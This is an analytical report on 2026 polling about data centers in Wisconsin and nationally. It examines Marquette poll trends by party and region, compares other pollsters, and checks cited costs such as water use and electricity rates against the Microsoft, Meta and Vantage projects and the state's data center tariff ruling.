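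April's 69% combines the two halves of the Google and Meta test. Among respondents who saw no company names, the figure was 67%, and July's wording didn't name any companies either. If January's didn't, the comparable figures are 62%, 67%, 71% and 73%, a steadier rise than in the published series.

The 11-point rise from January to July is too large to be sampling error if those samples were about as big as April's 982. It shows that opinion moved in the same direction outside Wisconsin, and no mention of Microsoft complicates the comparison. Among Republicans nationally, the share choosing costs also rose, from 53% in January to 62% in April and 66% in July.

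Marquette interviewed 1,023 adults in another national survey on September 2–9. *New Marquette Law School national survey finds Democrats expand lead* (Conway, 2026) reports among its highlights that majorities "continue to oppose data centers". The highlight gives no percentage, so the September figure would have to come from that wave's full results.

### How other pollsters ask

Most other pollsters ask whether people would oppose a data center near them. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports Gallup's finding that 70% of Americans opposed an AI data center in their local area, including 48% who were strongly opposed. The article came out in May, but Gallup did the interviews by telephone on March 2–18, according to The Washington Times (2026). The newspaper also gave figures of 56% for Democrats, 48% for independents and 39% for Republicans. These probably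 refer to strong opposition, because they are too low to include everyone who was opposed if the national total was 70%.

Later surveys found majorities of a similar size. *In a big way, data centers are underwater with the public* (Moen, 2026) reported at the end of August that the energy and climate news site Heatmap had found 75% somewhat or strongly opposed to a data center in their community. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* put opposition to new local data centers at 61%, up from 49% in its earlier survey. Majorities of Democrats (69%), Republicans (54%) and independents (53%) were opposed. Heatmap's 75% and Marquette's August figure of 78% come from different questions, so their closeness is partly a coincidence.

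Pew Research Center asks about separate effects of data centers rather than for an overall verdict. *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) compares answers from January with those from a survey of 10,548 adults in July and August. The share who said data centers are mostly bad for the environment rose from 39% to 54%. For home energy costs it rose from 38% to 50%, and for the quality of life of people nearby, from 30% to 49%. Fewer said they were mostly bad for local jobs (24%) or local tax revenue (21%), but both shares had also risen by nine points.

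None of Pew's figures comes near 78%, mainly because Pew gives people more ways to avoid taking a side. Its January answer options included "neither good nor bad" and "not sure", and between 22% and 28% chose "not sure" on the jobs, energy and environment items. Few of the rest were positive. In the summer survey, only 4% thought data centers were mostly good for the environment, with the same share for energy costs and for quality of life.

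Pew's January figures appear in two forms. The results document from the Pew Research Center (2026) has 53% saying data centers are "mostly bad" for the environment, while Kennedy's trend table has 39% for the same month. On each item that appears in both, Kennedy's figure is about three-quarters of the one in the results document. This would make sense if Pew asked only people who had heard of data centers and Kennedy recalculated the results as shares of all adults. The 39% is the right figure to compare with the summer figure of 54%.

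Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, also found a jump in opposition to local construction between December 2025 and September 2026. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) reports that most Americans wanted to slow or halt construction. Navigator's trend begins in December, and Pew's and Marquette's national trends begin in January. These trends support the finding that opinion turned against data centers during 2026, but they can't show what happened in Wisconsin between October and December.

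The AP-NORC poll from September 2026 has limited relevance here. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) describes its main finding as growing concern over the past year about AI's environmental impact. Data centers account for much of that impact, but a person can worry about it without thinking that a data center's costs exceed its benefits.

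Other surveys show how much wording can change the result. In a June poll for The Center Square, Noble Predictive Insights had voters choose between two arguments. Beecher Local's *Poll* (2026) reported that 54% said more data centers were not worth the potential strain on local electricity, water and infrastructure, 29% said they were important for national security and competition with China, and 17% were unsure. The question named specific costs and benefits, which Marquette leaves respondents to consider for themselves, but omitted others, such as jobs and tax revenue.

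In a survey for the Napolitan News Service (2026), RMG Research told 1,000 registered voters that a data center houses the computers behind high-speed internet, which people use for remote work, education, telehealth, streaming and social media. It then asked whether they would favor a new one in their community; 49% were in favor and 40% were opposed.

Gallup had found 70% opposed only two months earlier. The surveys differ in other ways, including who took part and how, so the 30-point difference doesn't measure the effect of wording alone. But it's too large to be explained by sampling error, and the way each survey described data centers is an obvious reason for it. Gallup asked about an AI data center, while RMG listed popular services and didn't mention AI, electricity or water. Opinion evidently still depends on which uses and effects of data centers people have in mind.

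The table below lists the main results with the details a reader needs to compare them.

| Source | Interviews | Respondents | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones (Gallup) | March 2–18, 2026 | 1,000 adults | AI data center in local area | 70% oppose |
| Napolitan News Service (RMG) | May 5–6 | 1,000 registered voters | Data center in community, after a favorable description | 40% oppose, 49% favor |
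| Beecher Local (Noble) | June | Voters | Strain on local services or national security | 54% not worth the strain, 29% important for security |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June 16–July 19 | 1,320 adult citizens | New local data centers | 61% oppose |
| ARI (Morning Consult) | July 17–19 | 2,202 registered voters | Three positions and "not sure" | 29% costs greater, 42% benefits with stronger rules |
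| Kennedy (Pew) | July 20–August 9 | 10,548 adults | Good or bad for five separate things | 54% bad for the environment, 21% bad for local tax revenue |
| Marquette Law School Poll | July 22–29 | U.S. adults | Costs or benefits greater, forced choice | 73% costs greater |
| Moen (Heatmap) | Reported August 27 | – | Data center in community | 75% oppose |
| UMass Poll | Published September 14 | 1,000 Americans | AI data center in local community, with a middle answer | 65% oppose, 11% support |
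| ABC News (Ipsos) | Published October 21 | U.S. adults | New data centers in the United States | About two-thirds oppose |

The *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026), from the University of Virginia's National Security Institute, has run a series of national studies since June 2026, with more than 7,300 responses so far. It examines the psychological and social reasons for support and opposition, which a single question about costs and benefits can't show.

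## Which groups of voters moved

Democrats and independents accounted for nearly all of the rise between October 2025 and February 2026 in the share of voters who said the costs of data centers outweigh the benefits. Republicans' views barely changed in those months and turned against data centers mainly between February and July. By August, majorities of all three groups said the costs outweigh the benefits, but Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to say so.

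### The figures by party

In its August release, the Marquette Law School Poll published the costs share by party for five waves. The last column shows the partisan gap, which is the Democratic figure minus the Republican one.

| Wave | Republicans | Independents | Democrats | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 53% | 55% | 56% | 3 points |
| February 2026 | 55% | 76% | 85% | 30 points |
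| March 2026 | 62% | 69% | 77% | 15 points |
| July 2026 | 67% | 71% | 88% | 21 points |
| August 2026 | 64% | 80% | 94% | 30 points |

Party figures for September would have to come from that wave's crosstabs.

"Independents" here means people who lean toward neither party. In the October crosstabs from Marquette Law School (2025), 276 of the 846 respondents at first named neither party. Of these, 84 leaned Republican, 84 leaned Democratic, and 109 leaned toward neither. The 80% figure for independents therefore applies to about 13% of voters, not to the roughly one-third who at first named neither party.

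### The claim that Republicans moved first

Between October and February, the share saying the costs of data centers outweigh the benefits rose by 29 points among Democrats and 21 among independents, but by only two among Republicans. The Marquette Law School Poll's February release called Republican opinion "virtually unchanged". However, in Wisconsin Radio Network's *Marquette poll shows increased opposition to AI data centers*, Franklin describes the jump to a 70–30 split by February and adds that "we saw opposition rising among Republicans and independents", which most listeners would take as an account of who caused the jump.

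Franklin may have had another comparison in mind. Republicans did rise by seven points in Wisconsin between February and March, although independents fell by seven. Republican opposition also grew in Marquette's national surveys between January and April. The quotation is accurate about Republicans in the spring, but it shouldn't be used to explain the winter. (The same story contains the mistaken "even split" for October.)

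Two local radio reports made a smaller error in March. CWB Radio's *New Marquette Law School Poll Regarding Data Centers* (2026) and Civic Media's *Marquette Law School Poll measures statewide races and issues* both reported that 45% of Republicans thought the benefits outweighed the costs. That was the October figure, and the February figure was 43%. Both reports gave the correct figures for independents and Democrats.

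A writer could easily have made this mistake by copying from the wrong block of Marquette's February table, which lists October's figures directly below the new ones with the same row labels. Or the writer could have subtracted the 55% who chose costs from 100, forgetting the people who gave neither answer. CWB Radio credited its item to Wisconsin Radio Network, and an error in a network's script can reach many stations.

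The two-point discrepancy matters little for February, but more for tracking Republicans over time. In March, the Marquette Law School Poll found that 37% of Republicans said the benefits of data centers outweigh the costs, down six points from the published February figure of 43%. Starting from 45% makes the one-month fall look like eight points. The Daily Reporter (2026) reported all twelve party figures correctly in its story on the July poll.

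### How much each party contributed

A group's contribution to the statewide change is its share of voters multiplied by the change in its costs share. Marquette's samples were about 46% Republican, 13% independent and 42% Democratic in every wave. Those rounded figures add to 101%, so the table below uses shares from the October, July and August respondent counts, which are 45.6% Republican, 12.8% independent and 41.6% Democratic.

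For Democrats between October and February, the calculation is 0.416 × 29, or about 12 points.

| Period | Republicans | Independents | Democrats | Sum | Published change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October to February | +0.9 | +2.7 | +12.1 | +15.7 | +15 |
| February to March | +3.2 | −0.9 | −3.3 | −1.0 | −1 |
| March to July | +2.3 | +0.3 | +4.6 | +7.1 | +7 |
| July to August | −1.4 | +1.2 | +2.5 | +2.3 | +2 |
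| October to August | +5.0 | +3.2 | +15.8 | +24.0 | +23 |

The sums differ slightly from the published changes because Marquette rounds every percentage. The half-samples in October and August may also have had a slightly different party balance from the full waves.

Democrats accounted for about 12 points of the 15-point rise through February. Opinion shifted almost as much among independents, but they added less than three points because only one voter in eight is an independent by this definition. Over the whole period through August, Democrats accounted for about two-thirds of the rise and Republicans for a fifth.

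The statewide figure was stable between February and March because a rise among Republicans offset a fall among Democrats. Which party contributed more to the second rise therefore depends on the starting month. The increase from March to July came mostly from Democrats, but Republicans account for 5.5 of the six points gained from February to July. February is probably the better starting point because the Democratic figure was unusually low in March, and measuring from then counts the Democrats' recovery as new opposition.

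Few Democrats have yet to adopt the view most Democrats hold. If the remaining 6% had done so after August, the statewide figure would have risen by only another 2.5 points.

### Which changes are larger than chance

Party groups are much smaller than the full sample, so their margins of error are wider. In July, the crosstabs of the Marquette Law School Poll had 382 Republicans, 348 Democrats and 107 independents. October and August were worse, because only half of each sample got the data center question. That leaves roughly 193 Republicans, 176 Democrats and 55 independents in October. The August counts from the Marquette Law School Poll imply about 203, 185 and 57. (These are weighted counts, and the number of people interviewed in each group may have been a little different.)

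The ranges below use the same formula and design effects as the statewide figures. Those design effects seem to suit party groups as well, because the formula gives the same 6.4-point margin that Marquette published for 371 Republican primary voters in February.

| Group | Period | Change in costs share | 95% range | Larger than chance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | October to February | +29 | +18 to +40 | Yes |
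| Independents | October to February | +21 | +1 to +41 | Barely |
| Republicans | October to February | +2 | −9 to +13 | No |
| Democrats | February to March | −8 | −15 to −1 | Barely |
| Republicans | February to March | +7 | −2 to +16 | No |
| Republicans | February to July | +12 | +3 to +21 | Yes |
| Republicans | October to July | +14 | +3 to +25 | Yes |
| Democrats | October to August | +38 | +27 to +49 | Yes |
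| Independents | October to August | +25 | +3 to +47 | Barely |
| Republicans | October to August | +11 | −2 to +24 | No |

The shift among Democrats is beyond doubt. Even the bottom of its range, 18 points, is larger than the statewide rise to February.

The rise among Republicans since October passes the test in July but fails it in August, when the figure was three points lower and came from about half as many Republicans. February to July is the best single comparison because the full sample was asked the question in the same words both times. When waves are combined, Republicans averaged 54% in October and February and 66% in July and August, a rise of about 12 points with a range of 4 to 19. So Republicans did move, but the poll can't establish in which month. The rise to 62% in March, the first sign of this shift, could have been chance.

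In July, the Marquette Law School Poll reported that the costs share had "grown steadily among Republicans". The four figures available at the time did rise, but each change from one wave to the next could have been due to chance, and the August figure did not continue the rise.

The results for independents are the most likely to mislead. Marquette advises readers of its crosstabs that results for groups of fewer than 100 "have very high margins of error and should be disregarded". Well under 100 independents answered this question in October and August, and just over 100 did in each of the full waves. October's 55% has a margin of error of about 18 points. Independents probably turned against data centers over the winter, but the size of the shift is very uncertain. The later figures of 76%, 69%, 71% and 80% are consistent with a constant level of about 74%.

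The Democratic dip in March may be chance too, even though it is narrowly statistically significant at the 5% level. With three groups and four intervals between waves, there are twelve changes to test. Even if opinion had never moved, at least one of the twelve would reach that level nearly half the time.

The same caution applies to Marquette's August report that opposition had increased since July, by nine points among independents and six among Democrats. The 95% ranges for both increases include zero.

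### The partisan gap

Democrats were more opposed than Republicans by 3 points in October, 30 in February, 15 in March, 21 in July and 30 in August. October's half-sample was too small to detect a modest gap. The margin of error on the gap that month was about 14 points, so Democrats could have been anywhere from 17 points more opposed than Republicans to 11 points less. Even so, the gap grew from October to February by more than chance would explain, with a range of 11 to 43 points for the increase.

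It's less clear whether the gap really halved in March and then doubled again. If it had stayed at about 24 points from February to August, readings from polls of this size would vary this much about one time in 25. Some of the swing may be real, but the evidence that the parties converged in the spring and split again in the summer is thin.

The 30-point gap between Republicans and Democrats on data centers is modest for Wisconsin. In August, 64% of Republicans, 80% of independents and 94% of Democrats said the costs of data centers outweigh the benefits. Support for requiring paid family leave was nearly the same that month, at 64%, 79% and 93%. Majorities of both parties took the same side on both questions, with larger majorities among Democrats. By contrast, 87% of Republicans and 3% of Democrats approved in February of how Immigration and Customs Enforcement was doing its job.

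This was not clearly true of data centers in the winter. The margin of error on February's 55% for Republicans is about six points, so they may have been evenly divided. Franklin fairly described the figure to CWB Radio as "hardly a ringing endorsement." By July, 67% chose costs, so a majority of Republicans were plainly against the projects.

### Region

Marquette broke the question down by region in its February release:

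| Region | Costs outweigh benefits | Benefits outweigh costs |
|---|---|---|
| City of Milwaukee | 80% | 19% |
| Rest of the Milwaukee area | 62% | 37% |
| Madison area | 75% | 25% |
| Green Bay and Appleton area | 67% | 32% |
| Rest of the state | 75% | 22% |

The poll called this "only moderate variation", and the small size of the groups supports that reading. The most quotable figure, February's 80% in the city of Milwaukee, is also the least reliable. The city supplied 58 of 838 respondents in July and 62 of 891 in the August crosstabs. If its share was similar in February, the 80% is based on fewer than 60 people and has a margin of error of about 13 points.

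The low figure for the rest of the Milwaukee area is more reliable because it is based on perhaps 250 respondents. This region includes the suburbs and Port Washington, which has a large data center deal.

Party explains some of the difference between the city and its surroundings, because the city is heavily Democratic, but it doesn't explain the difference between those surroundings and the rest of the state. Trump's approval in October was similar in the Milwaukee television market outside Milwaukee County (51%) and in the north and west of the state (49%). In February, though, the share of voters who said the costs of data centers outweigh the benefits was 13 points higher in the rest of the state than in the Milwaukee area outside the city. That difference is slightly larger than chance would usually produce, but with ten possible pairs of regions, at least one pair is more likely to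 differ this much by chance.

These figures show where opposition was high, not where it rose. Measuring a regional trend would require October's figures from the crosstabs, but their first region covers all of Milwaukee County, while February's covers only the city.

### Sex, age, education and income

Marquette's releases don't report the Wisconsin question by sex, age, education or income, though the crosstabs do. The closest published summary is from Marquette's national survey in April. Wisconsin Public Radio reported that majorities of men, women, every age group and every income level in that survey thought the costs outweighed the benefits. Wisconsin's overall figure was almost identical that spring, so majorities of most of these groups in Wisconsin likely agreed, but the national survey can't establish this.

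Anyone who looks up the Wisconsin crosstabs should know in advance how much they can show. The October half-sample had about 200 men, 215 women, 150 people aged 60 or over, 165 college graduates and just under 70 people under 30. The margin on a group's change from October to February is therefore:

- 10 or 11 points for men and for women
- about 12 points for people aged 60 or over and for graduates
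- about 15 points for people aged 30–44 and for those aged 45–59
- about 19 points for people under 30

The poll would probably detect a shift of 15 points, the statewide average, among men, women, older voters and graduates, but it would often miss a shift of that size among young voters. It is even harder to show that one group moved further than another. Women would need to have moved about 15 points more than men for the difference to be larger than chance alone would likely produce.

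Income groups are even harder to compare between the two waves because Marquette changed the categories. The October crosstabs divide respondents at $40,000 and $75,000, and the July crosstabs divide them at $50,000 and $100,000. A difference between low-income voters in the two waves would partly reflect the new boundaries.

In Marquette's July poll, 14% of voters under 30 chose data centers as the issue that mattered most, compared with 2% to 5% in the older groups. Only 129 respondents were under 30, and the question did not measure whether voters supported or opposed data centers.

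### Net change and individual change

Marquette interviews a new sample for each wave, so its polls can show the net shift toward the view that data centers' costs outweigh their benefits. They can't show how many people changed their minds, or which ones.

If the October and February figures were exactly right, at least 15% of voters changed their answer, all of them switching to costs. But the February figure would also be 70% if all 45% who had not chosen costs in October switched to it and 30% of voters switched the other way, which means as many as 75% could have changed their answer. The true share is surely much closer to 15%, but some people must have moved in each direction, particularly if many opinions were as loosely held as they seem to have been in October.

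The same applies within each party. Republicans were "virtually unchanged" as a group, but some could have turned against data centers between October and February while about as many came to favor them. Likewise, if the figures are right and the group stayed the same, the 29-point rise among Democrats means that at least 29% of them moved to the view that costs outweigh benefits. The share would be higher if other Democrats moved away from that view.

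The party groups may not have kept the same members from poll to poll. Marquette records the party people name on the day of the interview, and leaners in particular can give a different answer a few months later. If some Republicans who disliked data centers began calling themselves independents, the share of Republicans who say the costs outweigh the benefits would fall without anyone changing their opinion. The steady 46–13–42 party balance doesn't rule this out, because party is one of the characteristics SSRS uses to weight each sample.

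A panel study, which interviews the same people repeatedly, would distinguish between these possibilities. Marquette's data are of little use for this. Even if the same SSRS panel members took part in October and February, only around 100 could have answered the data center question both times, and the real number is probably much smaller.

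## The costs and benefits voters named, checked against Wisconsin projects

In February 2026, Wisconsin voters most often named water use as a cost of data centers and jobs for technical workers as a benefit. Microsoft and Vantage expect to use little water at their Wisconsin sites, but the power plants that supply those sites could use far more. State regulators have ruled that We Energies' data center customers must pay for the plants built to serve them. Other customers still pay for some of the transmission lines, and could pay more if a data center closed early. The projects employ thousands of construction workers but relatively few permanent staff.

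Most of the evidence comes from three projects. Microsoft is building a $20 billion complex in Mount Pleasant, Meta is building a $1 billion data center in Beaver Dam, and Vantage is building a $15 billion campus in Port Washington for Oracle and OpenAI. The investment figures come from Wisconsin Watch, a nonprofit newsroom, where Tom Kertscher covered the projects' tax breaks.

### What voters chose from the lists

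The Marquette Law School Poll told respondents that data centers "come with both costs and benefits". It asked them to choose the two most important costs from a list of five, and did the same for benefits.

| Cost | Chose it | Benefit | Chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| High water use strains local water resources | 52% | New jobs for technical workers and others | 44% |
| AI is not something we should develop | 45% | New tax revenue for local communities | 35% |
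| Higher electricity costs for everyone else | 35% | Construction jobs | 25% |
| High electricity use requires new power plants | 31% | A new industry in the state | 21% |
| Industrial buildings replace farms or rural land | 20% | Helping the U.S. lead the world in AI | 18% |
| Saw no costs | 4% | Saw no benefits | 22% |

Most people used both of their choices. The 96% who saw any costs chose an average of 1.9 each, and the 78% who saw any benefits chose 1.8. The 35% for electricity costs includes only people who put them in their top two, so others may have worried about them too.

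The ranking also depends on how Marquette divided the subjects. Water is one item, but electricity is split into two, and the published figures don't show how many people chose both. Between 35% and 66% of respondents chose at least one electricity item, so electricity may have concerned more people than water did. Jobs are also split into two items, and between 44% and 69% of respondents chose at least one of them.

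The list omits some common complaints, including noise, air pollution, secret negotiations and tax breaks for large companies. People who cared most about one of these had to choose a different answer or none.

Unlike the other costs, the item on AI is a judgment about the technology. Someone who thinks nobody should develop AI would still object to a data center that used no water and paid all its own bills. That disagreement can't be resolved with figures from Wisconsin projects, but voters' views on the pace of AI development are closely related to their opinions on data centers.

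The lists also don't show which reason decided a person's overall view. Only 4% saw no costs, while 29% said the benefits outweigh the costs, so most of that 29% named at least one cost. The reasons may also have changed since February, when 70% said the costs were greater. WisBusiness' *MON AM News* (2026) reported 76% from the latest Marquette poll on November 9.

### Concern about electricity costs

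In the same survey, Marquette asked how concerned people were about the cost of electricity in general. Those who were more concerned were more likely to say the costs of data centers outweigh the benefits, although the middle two groups hardly differed.

| Concern about the cost of electricity | Costs outweigh benefits | Benefits outweigh costs |
|---|---|---|
| Very concerned | 75% | 24% |
| Somewhat concerned | 67% | 33% |
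| Not too concerned | 68% | 32% |
| Not at all concerned | 52% | 46% |

Even voters who were "not at all concerned" about electricity costs leaned against data centers, with a costs share of 52%, compared with 70% statewide. Worry about bills could therefore account for perhaps 18 points of the statewide share, and probably less, because people who worry about bills may also differ from others in party, income or views on big companies. The "not at all concerned" group is probably also small, so its 52% would have a wide margin of error.

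### Water at the data centers

Microsoft and Vantage both use closed-loop cooling, in which the same water repeatedly absorbs heat from the servers and cools down. Open systems need one to five million gallons of fresh water a day, according to CBS 58's *Data center deep dive*. Closed loops need much less water but more electricity.

The city of Racine supplies water to the Mount Pleasant site. The city projected that the site would use 2.8 million gallons a year in its first phase and 8.4 million once later phases open (Redman, 2025, *Racine releases records showing Microsoft data center would use 8 million gallons*). It released these projections only after an environmental group sued. A typical Wisconsin resident uses 56 gallons a day, so 8.4 million gallons would supply about 410 people for a year.

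Peak daily use is much higher. Racine projected up to 234,000 gallons a day in the first phase and 702,000 later; the later figure is as much as 12,500 people use. In both phases, the annual total equals 12 days of peak use, which suggests that the campus will use most of its water during short hot spells. A water utility has to build enough capacity for peak days, so the annual total alone understates the capacity the campus needs from Racine.

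Wisconsin Public Radio's *Microsoft Doesn't Fear Review of Its Data Centers by Great Lakes Compact* (2026) gives different figures. An official at the state Department of Natural Resources said Microsoft had reported an average of about 15,000 gallons a day and a peak of 468,000. These figures are almost exactly double Racine's first-phase projections, so they are probably for a stage between the first phase and the full campus.

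Supporters of Microsoft's data center project often say that it will use as much water in a year as four Olympic swimming pools hold. The Kenosha Area Business Alliance (KABA, 2025) used that comparison for the first phase and added that this amount was about half of what a car wash uses. Wisconsin Watch (2026) found that the claim applies only to the first data center. A second is under construction, and Microsoft plans 15 more.

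Even the larger figure is small compared with the water use once allowed at the site. In the Badger Institute's *Lake Michigan not imperiled by water needs*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said Foxconn, the electronics manufacturer that once planned a factory there, had permission to use more than seven million gallons a day. Foxconn could have used in little more than a day what Microsoft's campus would use in a year. Microsoft also expects to return about six million of its 8.44 million gallons to the municipal system, according to the USA Today Network's *Wisconsin data center boom will demand massive water, energy resources* (2026).

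In Port Washington, Vantage expects to use 22,000 gallons of water on a peak day, about as much as 65 homes use. The city told CBS 58 that this is less than 2% of its daily water use.

These are mostly the developers' own projections, and outsiders will find them hard to check. Data centers usually buy water from a city utility, so they don't need their own withdrawal permits and don't report to the state. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee found no data center listed as an individual user in the Great Lakes water use database. Microsoft told the USA Today Network that it would start publishing water use for each of its data center regions, but Vantage did not commit to doing so.

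Coolant is another unknown. Vantage said its system won't contain PFAS, a group of long-lasting chemicals that researchers have linked to some cancers. Microsoft wouldn't say whether its coolant contains them, but said it would collect any coolant with additives and dispose of it off-site.

The available figures give little reason to expect the two campuses to strain local water supplies in an ordinary year. The figures are also far below the threshold for a regional review under the Great Lakes Compact, which governs water withdrawals from the lakes. That threshold is a loss of five million gallons a day over any 90-day period.

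### Water at power plants

Most fuel-burning and nuclear power plants also need cooling water. Generating a data center's electricity accounts for 90% to 93% of its water footprint, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory research cited by the USA Today Network. Power plants already account for 73% of Wisconsin's annual water withdrawals, according to the Sierra Club's *Thirsty Power* (2026).

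Withdrawal is all the water a power plant takes in, and consumption is the part that evaporates or isn't returned to the source. Plants with once-through cooling withdraw far more water than plants with cooling towers, but they return nearly all of it, though warmer, while cooling towers consume most of what they take in. Wisconsin Public Radio reported that the state's ten largest power plants withdrew about 715 billion gallons in 2024 and consumed 9.7 billion, a little over 1%.

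Richerson (2025), in *Offsite Water Use of Data Centers*, estimated the water needed to generate power for Port Washington. The analysis, for the environmental group Clean Wisconsin, assumes that the campus runs at full power all day and gets its electricity from a single type of plant. The first phase needs 1,300 megawatts, or 31,200 megawatt-hours a day. A gas plant with a cooling tower withdraws 650 gallons per megawatt-hour and consumes 467, which gives:

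- 31,200 × 650 = 20.3 million gallons withdrawn a day
- 31,200 × 467 = 14.6 million gallons consumed a day

That consumption is more than 600 times the campus's own peak-day use. It would total 5.3 billion gallons over a year, more than half of what the state's ten largest plants lost in 2024. The same calculation with once-through cooling gives 1.9 billion gallons consumed.

News reports more often quote the same study's estimate of "at least 54 million gallons" a day. This is the amount of water withdrawn, not lost, and it assumes the campus grows to 3,500 megawatts and gets all its power from gas plants with cooling towers. Richerson's highest figure, 3.7 billion gallons a day, is for nuclear plants with once-through cooling, which would return more than 99% of the water.

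The actual amounts will depend on which plants We Energies builds and how often they run. Wind and solar farms use almost no water, and no data center runs at full power all the time. But generating electricity clearly accounts for most of these projects' water use. Voters who chose "local water resources" may have been right that data centers use a lot of water, but much of that use may be far from the sites.

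### Who pays for new power plants

A regulated utility normally adds the cost of a new plant to its rate base, the investments it recovers, plus a profit, from all its customers. This works reasonably well when demand grows slowly. But the data centers in Mount Pleasant and Port Washington could double demand at We Energies, southeastern Wisconsin's main electric utility, by 2030. The utility plans to spend $19.3 billion on new generation over five years, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *PSC Analysts Say We Energies' Data Center Rates Pose Risks to Customers* (2026). The Sierra Club (2026) compared the two campuses' projected electricity use to that of all 1.1 million We Energies residential customers.

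In March 2025, We Energies applied to the Public Service Commission, the state body that regulates utilities, for a special tariff for very large customers. A tariff is a published set of rates and conditions. Under one option, data centers would pay all the costs of a plant and receive all its power. Under another, they would pay 75% of the plant's fixed costs, and other customers would pay 25% of the fixed costs and all the fuel costs. In exchange, the other customers would get the revenue from selling the plant's electricity on the Midwest market.

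The utility expected its other customers to benefit from those sales. Andrew Field, an auditor on the commission's staff, objected that market prices are volatile and the revenue isn't guaranteed.

The Public Service Commission of Wisconsin approved the tariff on April 24, 2026, with major changes. Most of the changes in the table below come from its *PSC Overhauls We Energies' Data Center Tariff* (2026). The last row comes from a legal filing by Clean Wisconsin (2026) that describes the written decision of May 21.

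| Condition | We Energies' proposal | Commission's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Data center's share of a new plant | 100%, or 75% of fixed costs and no fuel | 100% |
| Smallest customer covered | 500 megawatts | 100 megawatts |
| Minimum contract | 10 years | 15 years |
| Who can avoid posting collateral | Customers with a BBB/Baa2 credit rating and enough assets, or anyone the utility exempts | Only customers that meet a higher credit standard |

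We Energies and its critics both wanted a special tariff for data centers but disagreed on its conditions. Richard Stasik, an executive at the utility's parent company, testified that household rates could rise 5% immediately if data centers paid the ordinary rates for large industrial customers. Those rates average the costs of new and older plants, so a data center would pay less than its new plants cost and other customers would make up the difference. Regulators sided with consumer and environmental groups on the most important conditions.

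Unions that expect to build the plants also supported a special tariff. The Wisconsin Examiner reported that a labor representative said at a hearing that the tariff would put the cost "exactly where it belongs", with the customers who need the power.

### A worked example

Suppose We Energies builds a $1 billion gas plant for one data center. The plant costs $100 million a year in depreciation, financing, profit and upkeep, plus $40 million in fuel. Suppose also that We Energies' 1.1 million households pay 40% of whatever the utility charges its other customers. These figures are illustrative, except for the number of households.

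Under the 75% option, the data center pays $75 million. Other customers pay the remaining $25 million and the $40 million for fuel, $65 million in all, and keep the revenue from electricity sales. If sales bring in $80 million, these customers gain $15 million. If prices fall and sales bring in $45 million, they lose $20 million. Households' share of that loss is $8 million, or about $7 per household.

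Under the rule the commission approved, the data center pays the full $140 million and households pay nothing for the plant.

If the data center closes after five years and the utility is paying off the plant over 30 years, about $833 million remains unpaid. The data center owes that amount, and if it can't pay, the utility can use the data center's collateral, such as a cash deposit or a bank's letter of credit. Without that collateral, the utility can ask the commission for permission to charge other customers for the plant, whose fixed costs might be $90 million a year by then.

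| Situation | Other customers pay per year | Average household pays per year |
|---|---|---|
| 75% option, high market prices | $15 million gain | $5 gain |
| 75% option, low market prices | $20 million | $7 |
| Approved rule, data center stays | $0 | $0 |
| Data center closes, collateral covers the debt | $0 | $0 |
| Data center closes without collateral, regulators add the plant to general rates | $90 million | $33 |

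The last row leaves out fuel and the value of the plant's electricity, which could reduce the burden on households. If the commission refused the request, the utility's shareholders would take the loss.

One plant is a small part of the planned construction. We Energies expects data centers to cover $5 billion in new generation costs in 2027 and 2028, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *State Regulators Change We Energies' Data Center Rates to Protect Customers* (2026). If five plants like the one in the example were all abandoned without collateral, the average household would pay about $160 a year.

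### What could still reach household bills

Collateral matters because a company's finances can collapse faster than a utility can respond. Kihm (2026), in *Direct Testimony of Steven Kihm on Behalf of Citizens Utility Board*, asked the commission to require collateral from every data center customer. The Citizens Utility Board represents ratepayers. Kihm pointed out that Moody's affirmed Enron's Baa1 credit rating only 34 days before the company filed for bankruptcy, so a good rating gives little warning. Kihm added that a company in trouble would struggle to get a letter of credit just when the utility needed one.

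The commission raised the required credit rating but didn't make collateral mandatory for everyone. This affected Oracle, whose BBB/Baa2 rating was exactly the minimum in We Energies' proposal. In June, the utility, Vantage and the developer Cloverleaf asked the commission to relax the new rules and let Oracle rely on a guarantee from its parent company. They cited Oracle's $40 billion in cash and equity value of almost $600 billion. Clean Wisconsin replied that Oracle's shares had just fallen more than 8% in a day and that its free cash flow in the last fiscal year was negative $23.7 billion. The commission declined to reopen the case, according to Clean Wisconsin's *State rejects bid to reopen AI data center tariff case* (2026).

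The April ruling left We Energies' existing customers paying about $63 million by 2027, and close to $100 million by 2028, for transmission lines that serve data centers, according to VernonReporter's *Wisconsin regulators*. If households paid the whole $63 million, each would pay $57, but businesses will pay part of it. The commission has limited power over these costs because federal regulators control transmission rates. As a stopgap, it set a minimum transmission payment for data centers based on their projected demand.

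These figures are hard to reconcile with We Energies' claim that its other customers won't pay any of the cost of serving data centers. The claim is much closer to the truth for power plants than for transmission lines.

In 2025, the commission approved $1.5 billion of We Energies gas plants to meet data center demand (Chavez, 2026, *To Understand Rising Energy Costs in Wisconsin*, Union of Concerned Scientists), before the special tariff existed. Tom Content, director of the Citizens Utility Board, a consumer advocacy group, told Wisconsin Public Radio that the utility should have applied for the tariff first. The approved tariff does let data centers take on the cost of existing plants as well as new ones.

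In Beaver Dam, Meta buys power from a different utility, Alliant Energy, under an individual contract. The campus would use six to eight times as much power as the city does now, according to Redman's *Public Service Commission criticizes Meta lack of transparency, approves data center contract* (2026). Wisconsin Watch (2026) wrote that the contract "bears little resemblance" to the We Energies tariff. The commission approved the contract in May but raised the charge for leaving early and told Alliant to write a standard tariff for future data centers, according to the Public Service Commission of Wisconsin's *PSC Ensures Stronger Public Transparency, Customer Protections* (2026). It also ordered an analysis of Alliant's costs with and without Meta, Wisconsin Public Radio reported. That analysis should eventually provide better evidence than either side's forecasts.

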